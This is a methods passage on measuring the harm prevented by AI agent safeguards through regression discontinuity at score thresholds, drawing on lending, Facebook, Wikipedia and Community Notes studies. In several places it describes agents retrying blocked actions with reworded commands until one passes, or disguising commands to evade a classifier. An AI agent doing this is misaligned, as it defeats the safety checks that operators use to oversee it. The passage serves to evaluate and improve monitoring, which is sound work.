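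A simple model shows why a lender might do this even if it never sold a loan. Let x be the probability that an applicant repays, and assume that those who default pay nothing back. Investigating an applicant costs a fraction c of the loan and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. The investigation saves (1 − x)s of the loan on average, so it is worth doing only if

x < 1 − c/s.

With invented values of c = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the lender investigates everyone whose chance of repaying is below 98%. Just below that threshold, about 2% of applicants would default, but the investigation catches half of them, so only about 1% of loans default. Just above it, the lender investigates nobody, and about 2% of loans default. The default rate doubles at the threshold without any securitization, even though the applicants above it are slightly safer.

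The main data that Keys and colleagues used contained only securitized loans. They could show that the number of these loans jumped at 620, but not that lenders sold a larger share of their loans above it. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. Their main results are for loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy:

| FICO cutoff | Default rate just below | Change in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
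|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

Defaults rose at both cutoffs, while the share of loans sold hardly changed. The number of loans rose too, from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620 among the sample's mortgages that were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Bubb and Kaufman also rejected the evidence from the state laws, because the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold.

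Keys and his co-authors replied that these figures mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. When they separated the markets, defaults and the share of loans sold both jumped at 620, but only for privately traded loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans in their sample had passed between the two kinds of owner. The cutoff also persisted in loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed.

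The sizes of the jumps were also a problem. In data from a single lender that Keys and his co-authors had used, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 percentage points, from about 12%. Such a small change in the chance of selling a loan seems unlikely to nearly double defaults. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the number of loans lenders kept and the default rate on those loans both jumped at 620. If jumps in securitized loans and defaults show that selling loans makes lenders careless, these results would equally show that keeping loans does.

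They also objected to the focus on loans with little documentation. The amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of its screening, and the share of such loans jumps at a score of 620. Studying only those loans therefore means comparing groups that the cutoff has already changed. A study of agents would make the same mistake if it included only sessions in which the agent finished its task, because a block can prevent the agent from finishing.

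Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both securitized and bank-held loans and again found that securitization affected screening of subprime loans with little documentation. They pointed to both the share of loans sold and the time taken to sell them, whereas Bubb and Kaufman had found no important jump in the time to sell. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013), in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, repeated the conclusion and suggested that stricter paperwork and better monitoring had kept lenders more careful in other parts of the market.

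Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the stronger case about the 620 cutoff. Lenders had their own reasons to treat applicants differently at that score, and the default rate alone is not enough to separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of securitization. Securitization may still have made lenders careless, but the jump in the default rate at 620 does not reliably measure how much.

This is a good reason to list every rule that uses a safeguard's score before looking at any outcomes, including rules in software that another team maintains. Shared defaults are a particular concern, because developers who copy the 0.7 from OpenAI's sample configuration might use it to trigger logging, warnings and human review as well as blocks, much as the 620 cutoff spread from letters of advice into the mortgage industry's software. It also helps to plot the share of actions blocked at each score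 rather than the number, which can jump just because the agent proposes more actions there.

### From loan applicants to agents

The parallel with agent safeguards is closest for direct harm, although lenders' outcome is easier to measure. De Giorgi and colleagues counted a card as in default once a payment was more than 90 days late, and the credit bureau already had the payment records. With an agent, somebody has to look for harm and decide what counts as harm.

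Lenders also know much more than agent companies about what happens after a refusal, because credit bureaus follow people from one lender to the next. Their records do have gaps. The Paraguayan bureau, for example, did not tell Azevedo and colleagues which loans people had taken out, and the law barred it from reporting defaults more than three years old. But no comparable bureau follows users from one company's agent to another's. If a safeguard blocks a deletion and the user then asks a different company's agent to do it, the first company's log will show a session that ended safely, and the estimate of net harm prevented will be too high.

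An even bigger difference is how soon an agent can try again. The business owners in the European study waited almost three years on average between applications, and Keys and colleagues note that improving a FICO score takes about three to six months. An agent can read the reason for a block and propose a reworded command within seconds, and the safeguard scores the new command separately. A single deletion might appear in the log as four blocked actions and a fifth that ran. If the fifth scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80, an analyst would count it as a just-allowed action and use it to estimate the harm that the first four would have done.

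## What has the design shown about other automated classifiers?

Moderation on social media and Wikipedia resembles agent safeguards more closely than lending does, because a program scores each comment or edit within moments and a user can try again almost as quickly as an agent can. The largest study to compare items on either side of a platform's threshold used Facebook comments.

### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

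Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that helped enforce Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, using 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. The classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1. If the score passed a lower threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment, warned its author, and suspended repeat offenders for a day. The estimates use the fuzzy ratio because user reports and other automated systems also affected which comments stayed up.

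The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold, and the first such comment in each thread, and counted what came afterwards. This is a sensible way to handle quick retries, because a reworded version of a deleted comment counts towards the outcome and does not enter the data as a separate case. However, someone whose first attempt scored far above the threshold could still enter the sample with a toned-down version.

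They counted later comments, and how often Facebook hid or deleted one, which was their measure of rule-breaking. Both outcomes exist whether or not the original comment survived. The main estimates for deletion were:

| Group | Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 comments or fewer | Later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
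| Threads with 20 comments or fewer | Later rule-breaking | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Later comments | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Later rule-breaking | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

In the short threads, rule-breaking by people other than the author of the deleted comment also fell, by 0.88 (0.22 to 1.53). In threads that already had more than 20 comments, the estimate was an increase of 2.3, but the interval (−3.0 to 7.6) was wide enough that deletion could have worked just as well there.

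Much of the improvement may come from people commenting less. In the short threads, deletion cut later comments by nearly half and rule-breaking by a little under two thirds. If the remaining comments had broken the rules at the same rate as before, rule-breaking would still have fallen by about 0.7, compared with the actual fall of 0.95.

The longer follow-up gives better evidence that deletion deterred people. Over 28 days, first-time offenders' commenting had more or less recovered (−2.0, with an interval from −10.1 to 6.1), while their rule-breaking was still down by 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29). Repeat offenders' rule-breaking fell by 0.28 (0.07 to 0.48), not counting the day of suspension. But the 28-day sample of first-time offenders had only 60,175 users, compared with 162,149 in the 7-day sample, so the two periods cover somewhat different groups of people.

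A more serious weakness is that Facebook's own moderation systems decided what counted as rule-breaking. If a warned user learned to phrase threats in a way the classifier missed, the count of violations would fall just as if the user had reformed. A study of agents that used later blocks as its outcome would have the same problem, because an agent that had learned to disguise its commands would look better behaved.

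Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any outcome the study measured. For first-time offenders over 7 days, the estimated change in rule-breaking was 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026), which rules out an effect close to the size of deletion's. The difference may be due to the warning that came with deletion. However, the two estimates also concern different comments, since the hidden ones had lower scores.

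The study passed the usual checks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis on user and thread activity from before the scored comment, where a jump at the threshold would have suggested a problem with the design, and none of the 48 estimates was significant. They found no suspicious surplus of comments just under either threshold, and modest changes to the bandwidth had little effect on the results.

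*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two newer randomized trials on hiding content, both run on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, the site filtered the feeds of 50,000 members, hiding posts and comments that a Google classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.70 or more. Another 50,000 members still saw everything. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but there was no significant change in how often members visited or how much they posted, including how much offensive content they created.

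This result applies to everything scored above 0.70, not just borderline cases, which is a big advantage over a discontinuity design. But the trial randomized who saw the content, so it provides little evidence about how people react when a site hides their own comments.

### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a machine learning system called ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. If the estimate passes one of three thresholds, a tool called RCFilters puts a coloured flag next to the edit in the list of recent changes. The edit is live either way, and other editors decide whether to revert it, so researchers can observe reverts on both sides of each threshold.

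TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used edits to 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 whose scores fell within 0.03 of a threshold. Their model gives these approximate chances that somebody reverts an edit to the English edition within 48 hours:

| Flag | Just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 17% |
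| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

Edits just below and just above a threshold should be about equally damaging, so the extra reverts above it mean that editors either missed a lot of damage without the flag or reverted too much with it. To find out which, TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked how often a third editor undid the revert. For edits by people without an account, third editors undid about 3.1% of reverts just below the middle threshold and 2.8% just above it. The extra reverts therefore seem to have been at least as justified as the others, unless the flag also influenced the third editors.

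A coloured dot nearly doubled or tripled the rate at which people acted on much the same material, which is a reason for caution about relying on reviewers to find harm when studying a safeguard.

Flags also narrowed the gap in how often editors reverted unregistered and registered users. Without a flag, they were much more likely to revert people without an account than registered editors with similar scores. At the middle threshold, the flag raised the revert rate from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered editors and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones, which closed most of the gap. At the lowest threshold, the rate rose from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered editors and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered ones.

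The pattern was different for editors who had an account but no profile page, another sign of inexperience. At the lowest threshold, the flag raised reverts from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a page and only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap widened. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had less confidence in the top threshold because they knew of bots on some editions that automatically reverted edits above it, the same problem as at the 620 credit score.

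Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, studied the same tool on 17 of these editions and found much smaller effects. Overall, a flag at the top threshold raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points. A flag at the lowest threshold raised the odds of a revert by about 2%, whereas the first study found that it more than tripled the odds.

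Community size may be part of the explanation. Wang and Zhu found that the lowest flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5 in small editions, close to the first study's overall figure, but did not increase them in medium or large ones. The top flag's effect was clearest in large editions, at around 3.6 points. They suggest that editors in large communities concentrate on the worst vandalism, while those in small ones look for anything that might be damaging. The lower two flags also had the most effect on articles that few people were editing.

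The results for fairness were also mixed. At the lowest threshold, flags narrowed the gap between registered and anonymous editors in small editions, widened it in medium ones, and had no detectable effect on it in large ones. At the higher thresholds, Wang and Zhu found no significant difference between the two groups.

Community size can't account for the whole disagreement, since most of the edits in the second study came from large editions. Another possible reason is that Wikipedia changed its thresholds over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to work out which threshold applied to each edit, while Wang and Zhu's model has a single threshold for each filter in each edition. If the real threshold had moved, their model would have treated some unflagged edits as flagged and some flagged edits as unflagged, which would shrink the jump. This is only a guess, because the studies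 also sampled edits differently, but the possibility is a good reason for a safeguard's operator to store the current threshold with every score.

### Community Notes on X

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, can write notes that correct misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score, which is high only if raters who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. X shows the note to the public if it scores at least 0.40. The score comes from human ratings rather than a classifier reading the text, but the threshold works the same way.

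Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, asked whether people keep writing notes if X publishes their first one. People can write a second note whether or not X published their first, so this outcome can be measured on both sides of the publication threshold. In a revised version with data up to June 2026, they estimate that publication raised the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, with a 95% interval of −3.3 to 23.5 points.

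They conclude that publication does not seem to be a significant factor in whether authors stay, but the interval is too wide to exclude an effect of 20 points, which would be very important for a project that publishes only about a tenth of its notes.

The estimate is imprecise for two main reasons. Only about 10,000 of the 134,525 first notes scored close enough to 0.40 to enter it. The researchers also had to recalculate each note's score from all the ratings it ever received, because reconstructing the score at each moment would have taken far more computing power. A note that X published at 0.41 might therefore have a different recalculated score. This mismatch made the design fuzzy, and the researchers left out notes within 0.01 of the threshold, where the recalculated score was least reliable. They also looked for jumps at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, where there should be none, and found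 no significant ones.

Other studies have used the 0.40 threshold to measure how a note affects the post it corrects, which stays up whether or not X shows the note. An early one, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no clear jump in retweets or likes. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. Half of a post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear, so most of the total engagement happened before the note could affect it. When Chuai and colleagues instead compared reposts before and after each note appeared, using similar posts without a note as controls, they found a 62% reduction.

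Authors seem to respond to a public note by deleting the post. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion rose by 103% at the threshold (99% interval from 80% to 130%), although they could not see whether each deletion came before or after the note. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* also used the threshold and found a smaller increase in deletions, which the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* gives as 32%, based on 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025.

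Deleting a post does not necessarily change how its author behaves afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users after their first public correction. One check compared them with users whose posts had notes that scored at least 0.35 but were not shown. The estimated change in posting activity was close to zero (0.013, interval −0.047 to 0.077). The study was a before-and-after comparison with a control group, not a regression discontinuity, but it used near misses for the same reason a regression discontinuity does. Facebook's deletions had more effect on later behaviour, perhaps because Facebook could suspend people who broke the rules again.

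### The outcome nobody measured

None of these studies estimates the harm that a removed item would have done if it had stayed up. The Facebook researchers counted what people posted next, but they didn't measure how often a comment just above the deletion threshold would have frightened someone or encouraged violence. Most of the benefit of deleting a threat presumably comes from people not reading it, so their results can't show whether Facebook set its threshold too high or too low.

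The Facebook results correspond to the row for other harm in the session in the worked example for agents, but they have no equivalent of the row for harm from the action itself. Other harm rose after a block in that example, whereas later rule-breaking on Facebook fell after a deletion. Agents may not respond as Facebook users did, because a user who has received a warning risks losing the right to post, while an agent whose command has failed still has a task to finish and may look for another way to do it.

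Wikipedia is the only case here where researchers could measure damage directly on both sides of the threshold. A flagged edit goes live and stays in the page's history just like an unflagged one, so volunteers could grade edits from both sides without knowing which were flagged. That would test whether damage is continuous at the threshold, which nobody can do for an agent's blocked actions. Wang and Zhu ran a weaker version of this test, using features such as edit length and number of links, and found no detectable jumps.

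These studies show that a platform's ordinary records can support the design at large scale. The Facebook researchers did not have to change any moderation decisions, and they worked with anonymized data without looking at individual users' records. But they needed a huge log because so little of it was near a threshold. The 412 million comments yielded about 191,000 short threads and 162,000 first-time offenders for the deletion estimates.

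Facebook's systems had already recorded every later comment and deletion, which made samples of that size possible. With an agent, people have to judge the harm, so the number of narrowly allowed actions they can review may limit the study more than the size of the log does.

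## How would the study be run on a log of agent actions?

The study starts from a log with one row for each scored action. Each row records the score, the threshold in force at the time, whether the action ran, and the session it came from. Researchers then have to add a column for harm. Most of the hard choices come before any regression is run, and the first is which number to use as the score.

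### Finding a score

A check like OpenAI's returns a confidence and compares it with a threshold, so that confidence is the score. For a filter that only answers yes or no, the score has to be derived. If a language model answers in a single token, as the first stage of auto mode does, it assigns a probability to "yes" and another to "no" before it answers. The score can be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the system always picks the more likely answer, it flags an action when this score is at least 0.5, so c = 0.5. The operator has to store the score when the filter runs or recompute it later with the same model version and input.

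These fractions tend to lie very close to 0 or 1, so an analyst may prefer the log-odds, ln[S / (1 − S)], which spread them out and put the threshold at zero. Changing the scale affects which other actions count as near the threshold, but the marginal harm rate stays the same because the same actions sit at the threshold on either scale.

*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) describes a method that would suit an outsider who can run the filter but sees only its answers. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of each case, runs the filter on them, and records the share that get a yes. The analyst then drops cases with a share of 0 or 1, because they are far from the boundary, and compares the remaining cases that got a yes with those that got a no, holding the share constant.

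Narita and Yata applied this to the rule that decided which American hospitals could get COVID-19 relief money. A plain regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take in 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With the share held constant, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect. Altered copies would be harder to make for agent actions than for hospital records, because a hospital's figures can be changed slightly, while changing one character of a deletion command may make it delete a different folder.

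Auto mode's second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags. An action just below the first threshold runs, and one just above it runs unless the second stage blocks it. Based on Anthropic's error rates, the second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags and about 11% of the overeager ones. Crossing the first threshold may therefore raise the chance of a block only slightly, which makes the design fuzzy.

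Suppose the harm rate is 2% just below the first threshold and 1.1% just above it, where the second stage blocks one action in ten. The fuzzy ratio is 0.9 percentage points divided by 0.10, so 9% of the actions that the second stage would block at the threshold would do harm if they ran. Dividing by 0.10 also makes the standard error about ten times as large. Reviewers would have to look for harm on both sides of the threshold, since most actions above it ran.

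Some actions have no score, including the file reads and project edits that auto mode lets through. Anthropic notes that actions already covered by a user's own permission rules also have no score, unless those rules are very broad. Unscored actions cannot be included in the comparison at the threshold, but any harm they do still counts towards session harm.

### Scores with few values

Cloudera's judge scores actions in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a language model may well give multiples of five more often than other numbers. A log of a million actions could then have only two or three distinct scores near the threshold. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that the usual regression methods in effect treat each distinct value as a single observation, and they recommend counting the distinct values first. In their example, a Canadian university put students on probation if their grade average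 fell below a cutoff, and its 40,582 students had only 429 different averages.

That was enough for an ordinary analysis, but three values would not be. The simplest alternative is to use the harm rate at the nearest allowed score as the estimate for the nearest blocked score. Regression then can't correct for any rise in harm between the two scores, so the analyst has to argue that the rise is small.

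The log may also round the score, even though the safeguard decides on the exact one. With a threshold of 0.80, an action logged at 0.80 might have scored 0.796 and run, or scored 0.804 and been blocked. Dong and Kolesár (2023), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, found that 23% of the regression discontinuity papers they surveyed in leading economics journals had an error in the running variable, most often from rounding or grouping. Their remedy is to drop the cases whose logged score could belong to either side and then analyse the logged score as if it were exact. The estimate then describes actions with a logged score of 0.80, a slightly wider group than those at exactly 0.80. If the log always rounds down, so that 0.796 becomes 0.79, no cases need to be dropped.

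### Choosing the unit

An agent can propose hundreds of actions in a session. To estimate direct harm, the analyst can use every just-allowed action, because each has its own outcome. An action is whatever the safeguard scores as a single unit, such as a chain of joined shell commands in auto mode. It makes sense to mark any action that follows a block in the same session, since it may be a reworded retry.

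Session harm is harder to analyze because a session has one final outcome but many scores, and the analyst has to pick one as the running variable. The highest score can give the wrong answer, although it seems the obvious choice because it reaches the threshold exactly when the safeguard blocked something. Hospital data illustrate the problem.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, considers hospitals that compute a risk score for each patient again and again and send staff an alert when it crosses a threshold. In the simplest version there are two assessments and the threshold is zero. Let X be the first score and Z the second score that the patient would have had without an earlier alert. An alert at the first assessment lowers the second score by K, or raises it if K is negative:

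second score = Z − K if X ≥ 0, and Z otherwise

M = the larger of the two scores

A patient gets an alert at some point exactly when the maximum, M, is zero or more. But for patients with an early alert, M depends partly on the alert's effect.

In Hait's example, X and Z are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The risk of a bad outcome is 40% plus 20 percentage points times Z, and an alert lowers it by 4 points. After an early alert, the second score falls by 1 for half the patients and rises by 1 for the other half.

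None of the patients whose maximum is just below zero had an alert. Half of them have a first score just below zero and a second score between −1 and 0, averaging −0.5. For the other half, the second score is the one just below zero. The average of Z across both halves is −0.25.

Among the patients whose maximum is just above zero, half crossed at the second assessment, so their Z is about zero. The rest crossed at the first assessment, but only some of the patients who crossed then are still in the comparison. If the alert raised a patient's second score by 1, that score is now well above zero, so the patient's maximum is no longer near the threshold. If the alert lowered it by 1, the first score remains the maximum even for patients who would otherwise have had a very high second score. Those who remain have an average Z of 0, instead of the −0.5 it would have been without the feedback.

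| Maximum score | Average Z | Risk without an alert | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0 | −0.25 | 35% | 35% |
| Just above 0 | 0 | 40% | 36% |

A true reduction of 4 points therefore appears as an increase of 1 point. Each side has the same number of patients, so a test for a jump in the density of scores would find none. More data do not remove the bias, because the two groups differ even very close to the threshold. In Hait's simulations of this case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients and 32.5% with 200,000.

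The first score avoids the problem because no alert has yet affected it. In the example, everyone just above zero at the first assessment gets an alert then, and half of those just below zero get one at the second assessment. So crossing the threshold at the first assessment raises the chance of an alert by 50 percentage points and lowers the risk by 2 points. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives the correct 4-point reduction. In simulations, the fuzzy estimate from the first score averaged −3.91 points, but it varied about twice as much from sample to sample as the estimate from the maximum.

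This works only if early and late alerts have the same effect, and if crossing the threshold at the first assessment affects the outcome only by changing whether the patient gets an alert. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of an alert with that of its timing. Hait's model is deliberately simple, with no patients leaving early. Hait has not shown that feedback in both directions occurs in any real hospital.

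A block may change an agent's later scores, lowering them if the agent switches to a safer method or raising them if it tries more drastic commands. If so, an analyst who used each session's highest score would be comparing different kinds of session on the two sides of the threshold.

The first action in a session that scores close to the threshold is a better choice than the session's first action, which is usually trivial and so of little use. The Facebook study similarly used each person's first comment in the window. The analyst should also leave out sessions in which the safeguard had blocked something before the chosen action. Both rules depend only on what happened before that action and on whether its score was close to the threshold, not on which side of the threshold it fell.

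The comparison then gives the effect of a session's first block, with the safeguard still running afterwards on both sides of the threshold. An operator probably wants to know this effect, and estimating it does not require early and late blocks to have the same effect. The comparison is not very informative about the effect of a fifth block in a session where the safeguard blocks the agent repeatedly.

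The study must keep following users after a session ends, or it will miss what they do next. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode can't ask anyone, so it ends the process.

### When the score itself is noisy

Some safeguards give the same action a different score each time. A language model that reasons before scoring might give an action 0.79 on one run and 0.82 on the next. If the threshold is between those scores, chance decides whether the action is blocked. This is better for the study than having to assume that actions on either side of the threshold are alike.

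*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on this idea. It models each case's score as an unobserved underlying value, U, plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the threshold is 0.80, an action with U = 0.78 has about a 25% chance of being blocked, and one with U = 0.80 has a 50% chance. With U = 0.70 the chance is below one in 2,000, so the noise provides almost no information about such actions.

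The analyst cannot simply compare the two sides, since blocked actions will still have higher values of U on average. The method corrects for this with weights. Let γ(s) be the weight for a case with score s, and let p(s | u) be the probability density of that score for a case whose underlying value is u. The average weight given to cases of type u is

h(u) = ∫ γ(s) p(s | u) ds

where the integral covers only the scores on one side of the threshold. A computer searches for one set of weights below the threshold and another above it that make h(u) nearly the same on both sides for every u. The two weighted groups then contain almost the same mix of underlying cases, so a difference in their outcomes reflects the treatment. The search also limits how much the weights vary, because very uneven weights make the estimate imprecise. Any imbalance that remains goes into the confidence interval as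 possible bias.

Eckles and colleagues tried this on 11,306 South African patients with HIV. Under the guidelines of the time, patients with fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre of blood qualified for immediate drug treatment. The researchers tested whether qualifying kept patients in contact with the clinics a year later. To estimate the noise in CD4 counts, they used a separate study that had measured 553 people twice. They estimated that someone with a true count of 350 would get a result below about 290 or above about 420 roughly a third of the time.

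The new method estimated the effect at 11.1 percentage points, plus or minus 10.2. A standard regression discontinuity estimate was 17.0, plus or minus 7.6. The new interval is wider because the method relies only on the randomness of the blood test and doesn't assume a smooth relationship between CD4 counts and staying in care.

The analyst must know how the noise is distributed, for example from repeated measurements. Underestimating the noise only makes the estimates less precise, but overestimating it leads the analyst to treat real differences in risk as chance. The noise must also be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same U. Random sampling inside the safeguard's model meets this condition, but variation caused by the agent's choice of words does not, since the wording may be related to how dangerous the action is.

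An operator can rescore a logged action repeatedly without running it, whereas nobody can take the same blood sample a hundred times. If 40 of 100 rescorings reach the threshold, the action had about a 40% chance of being blocked. The operator hardly needs the weights above, because it knows each action's chance directly. An action that ran despite a 40% chance of being blocked represents 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, of a similar action that the safeguard blocked. Multiplying each allowed action's harm by this ratio of its chance of being blocked to its chance of being allowed, then adding up the results, estimates the direct harm prevented by blocking actions that the safeguard could also have allowed.

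This estimate needs no continuity assumption, but the rescoring must reproduce the original conditions, including the model version and its full input. If the agent resubmits the same command until it gets through, the analyst should count only the first attempt. If the safeguard takes its score from the probability of a single token, rescoring will return almost exactly the same number every time. The analyst then has no noise to use and has to go back to the ordinary comparison.

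### Deciding what counts as harm

When Anthropic graded flagged sessions, it had a model score each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, and Anthropic gives three reference points:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
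| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This matters because a user may deliberately ask the agent to delete a production table, and an operator may not want to count that as harm. The analyst should decide how to count such cases before looking at the results.

The severity grades rank incidents, but the distances between grades have no fixed meaning, so one leak graded 10 is not equivalent to two incidents graded 5. It is safer to choose a severity level, such as 7, and estimate the share of actions graded at or above it. Repeating the analysis at other levels shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice. Operators who can estimate the dollar losses from each incident could use those instead, though a single huge loss may dominate the estimate.

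A study at the threshold would have to change this procedure in two ways. Anthropic graded whole sessions, which works for measuring session harm, but estimating direct harm requires grading the action itself. Anthropic also graded only flagged sessions. If its safety pipeline is more likely to flag sessions that contain high scores, harm among flagged sessions will not follow the same curve as harm in general. Reviewers should grade all the actions near the threshold or a random sample of them.

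Graders should not see the safeguard's score. A grader who sees that an action scored 0.79 knows that a classifier almost blocked it, and on Wikipedia a coloured flag changed how editors treated very similar edits. If high scores make graders suspicious, recorded harm will rise as scores approach the threshold even where true harm does not, and that rise will affect the regression's estimate.

A similar bias can enter when the grader is a model closely related to the safeguard. Both may mistake the same harmless command for a dangerous one, and the safeguard's mistakes would then be labeled correct. Giving the grader evidence that the safeguard lacked helps. Auto mode's classifier, for example, never sees tool output, whereas a grader can check whether a deletion succeeded and whose job it removed.

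Hiding the block itself from graders is harder when they grade the harm a session caused. Researchers can delete the denial message from the transcript, but the agent's next step often reveals the block. Graders could instead examine the files, databases and accounts as the session left them, without reading the transcript.

Grading errors matter most when harm is rare. If graders detect a share d of harmful actions and wrongly label a share f of harmless ones, the recorded rate is

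recorded rate = d·m + f·(1 − m)

where m is the true rate. With m = 2%, d = 90% and f = 0.1%, the recorded rate is 1.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. With m = 1 in 10,000 and the same grader, it is about 11 in 10,000, and more than nine in ten of the recorded harms are mistakes. For rare harms, then, people need to check every case that a model grader marks as harmful.

### Fitting the line

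For direct harm, the standard estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the allowed actions within a bandwidth h below the threshold. The analyst chooses a and b to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [Yᵢ − a − b(Sᵢ − c)]², over all actions with c − h ≤ Sᵢ < c

Here Yᵢ is 1 if action i did harm and 0 if not. The intercept, a, is the height of the line at the threshold, so it estimates m(c). Estimating session harm also requires a second line above the threshold.

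Fitting a line makes the estimate less precise than averaging would. The standard error of a simple average of N actions is √[m(1 − m)/N]. With 4,000 actions and 2% harm, as in the worked example with a threshold of 0.80, that comes to 0.22 percentage points. A line has to extend to the edge of the data, where an error in its slope has the greatest effect. If scores are evenly spread across the window and every action has equal weight, the variance of the intercept is

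[m(1 − m)/N] × [1 + (h/2)² / (h²/12)] = 4m(1 − m)/N

Here h/2 is the distance from the middle of the window to the threshold, and h²/12 is the variance of the scores. Quadrupling the variance of the estimate doubles its standard error, to about 0.44 points.

A wider bandwidth brings in more actions but makes a straight line a worse description of the curve. If the slope of m(s) changes by at most B per unit of score, a line fitted to evenly spread scores can miss m(c) by up to Bh²/12. To see the trade-off, take B = 10. The slope could then change, within a distance of 0.02, from flat to the rise in the earlier example, where harm went from 1.8% to 2.2%. If harm is about 2% throughout and every 0.02 of score contains 4,000 actions, the errors in percentage points are:

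| Bandwidth | Actions | Standard error | Largest bias | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 0.04 | 8,000 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.06 | 12,000 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Of these three bandwidths, 0.04 gives the smallest combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Dong and Kolesár recommend confidence intervals that allow for the largest possible bias as well as sampling error. Allowing for that bias widens the 95% interval at a bandwidth of 0.04 from ±0.61 to ±0.67 points. These wider intervals are valid at any bandwidth, and for scores with few distinct values, if B is large enough.

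Choosing the limit B takes judgement, because no method can estimate it from the same data and still guarantee valid intervals that adapt to the estimate. In the HIV study, a common rule of thumb gave a limit of 1.46, while the noise in the blood test guaranteed only a limit of 31.3. With the larger limit, Eckles and colleagues got an effect of 7.1 points, plus or minus 13.0, so the conclusion depended on how smooth one believed the curve was. A safeguard's operator can at least check how sharply the curve bends across the whole range below the threshold, where every action ran.

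Standard errors also have to account for correlation between actions in the same session. An agent that misunderstands a request may do the same harmful thing five times, which provides less information than five harms from separate sessions. Clustering by session corrects for this by treating sessions, rather than actions, as independent. With five actions per session and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so the standard error rises from 0.44 to 0.59 points. If one customer runs the same script every night, clustering by customer would be better.

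### How many actions the study needs

The same formula gives the sample size. To get a standard error equal to a fraction r of the harm rate, the number of allowed actions in the window has to be about

N = 4(1 − m) / (r²m)

If the standard error is a quarter of the rate (r = 0.25), the 95% interval runs from about half the estimated rate to one and a half times it. That is precise enough for an operator to judge roughly how much harm borderline blocks prevent.

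| Harm if allowed at the threshold | Actions needed in the window | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,136 | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63,936 | 64 |
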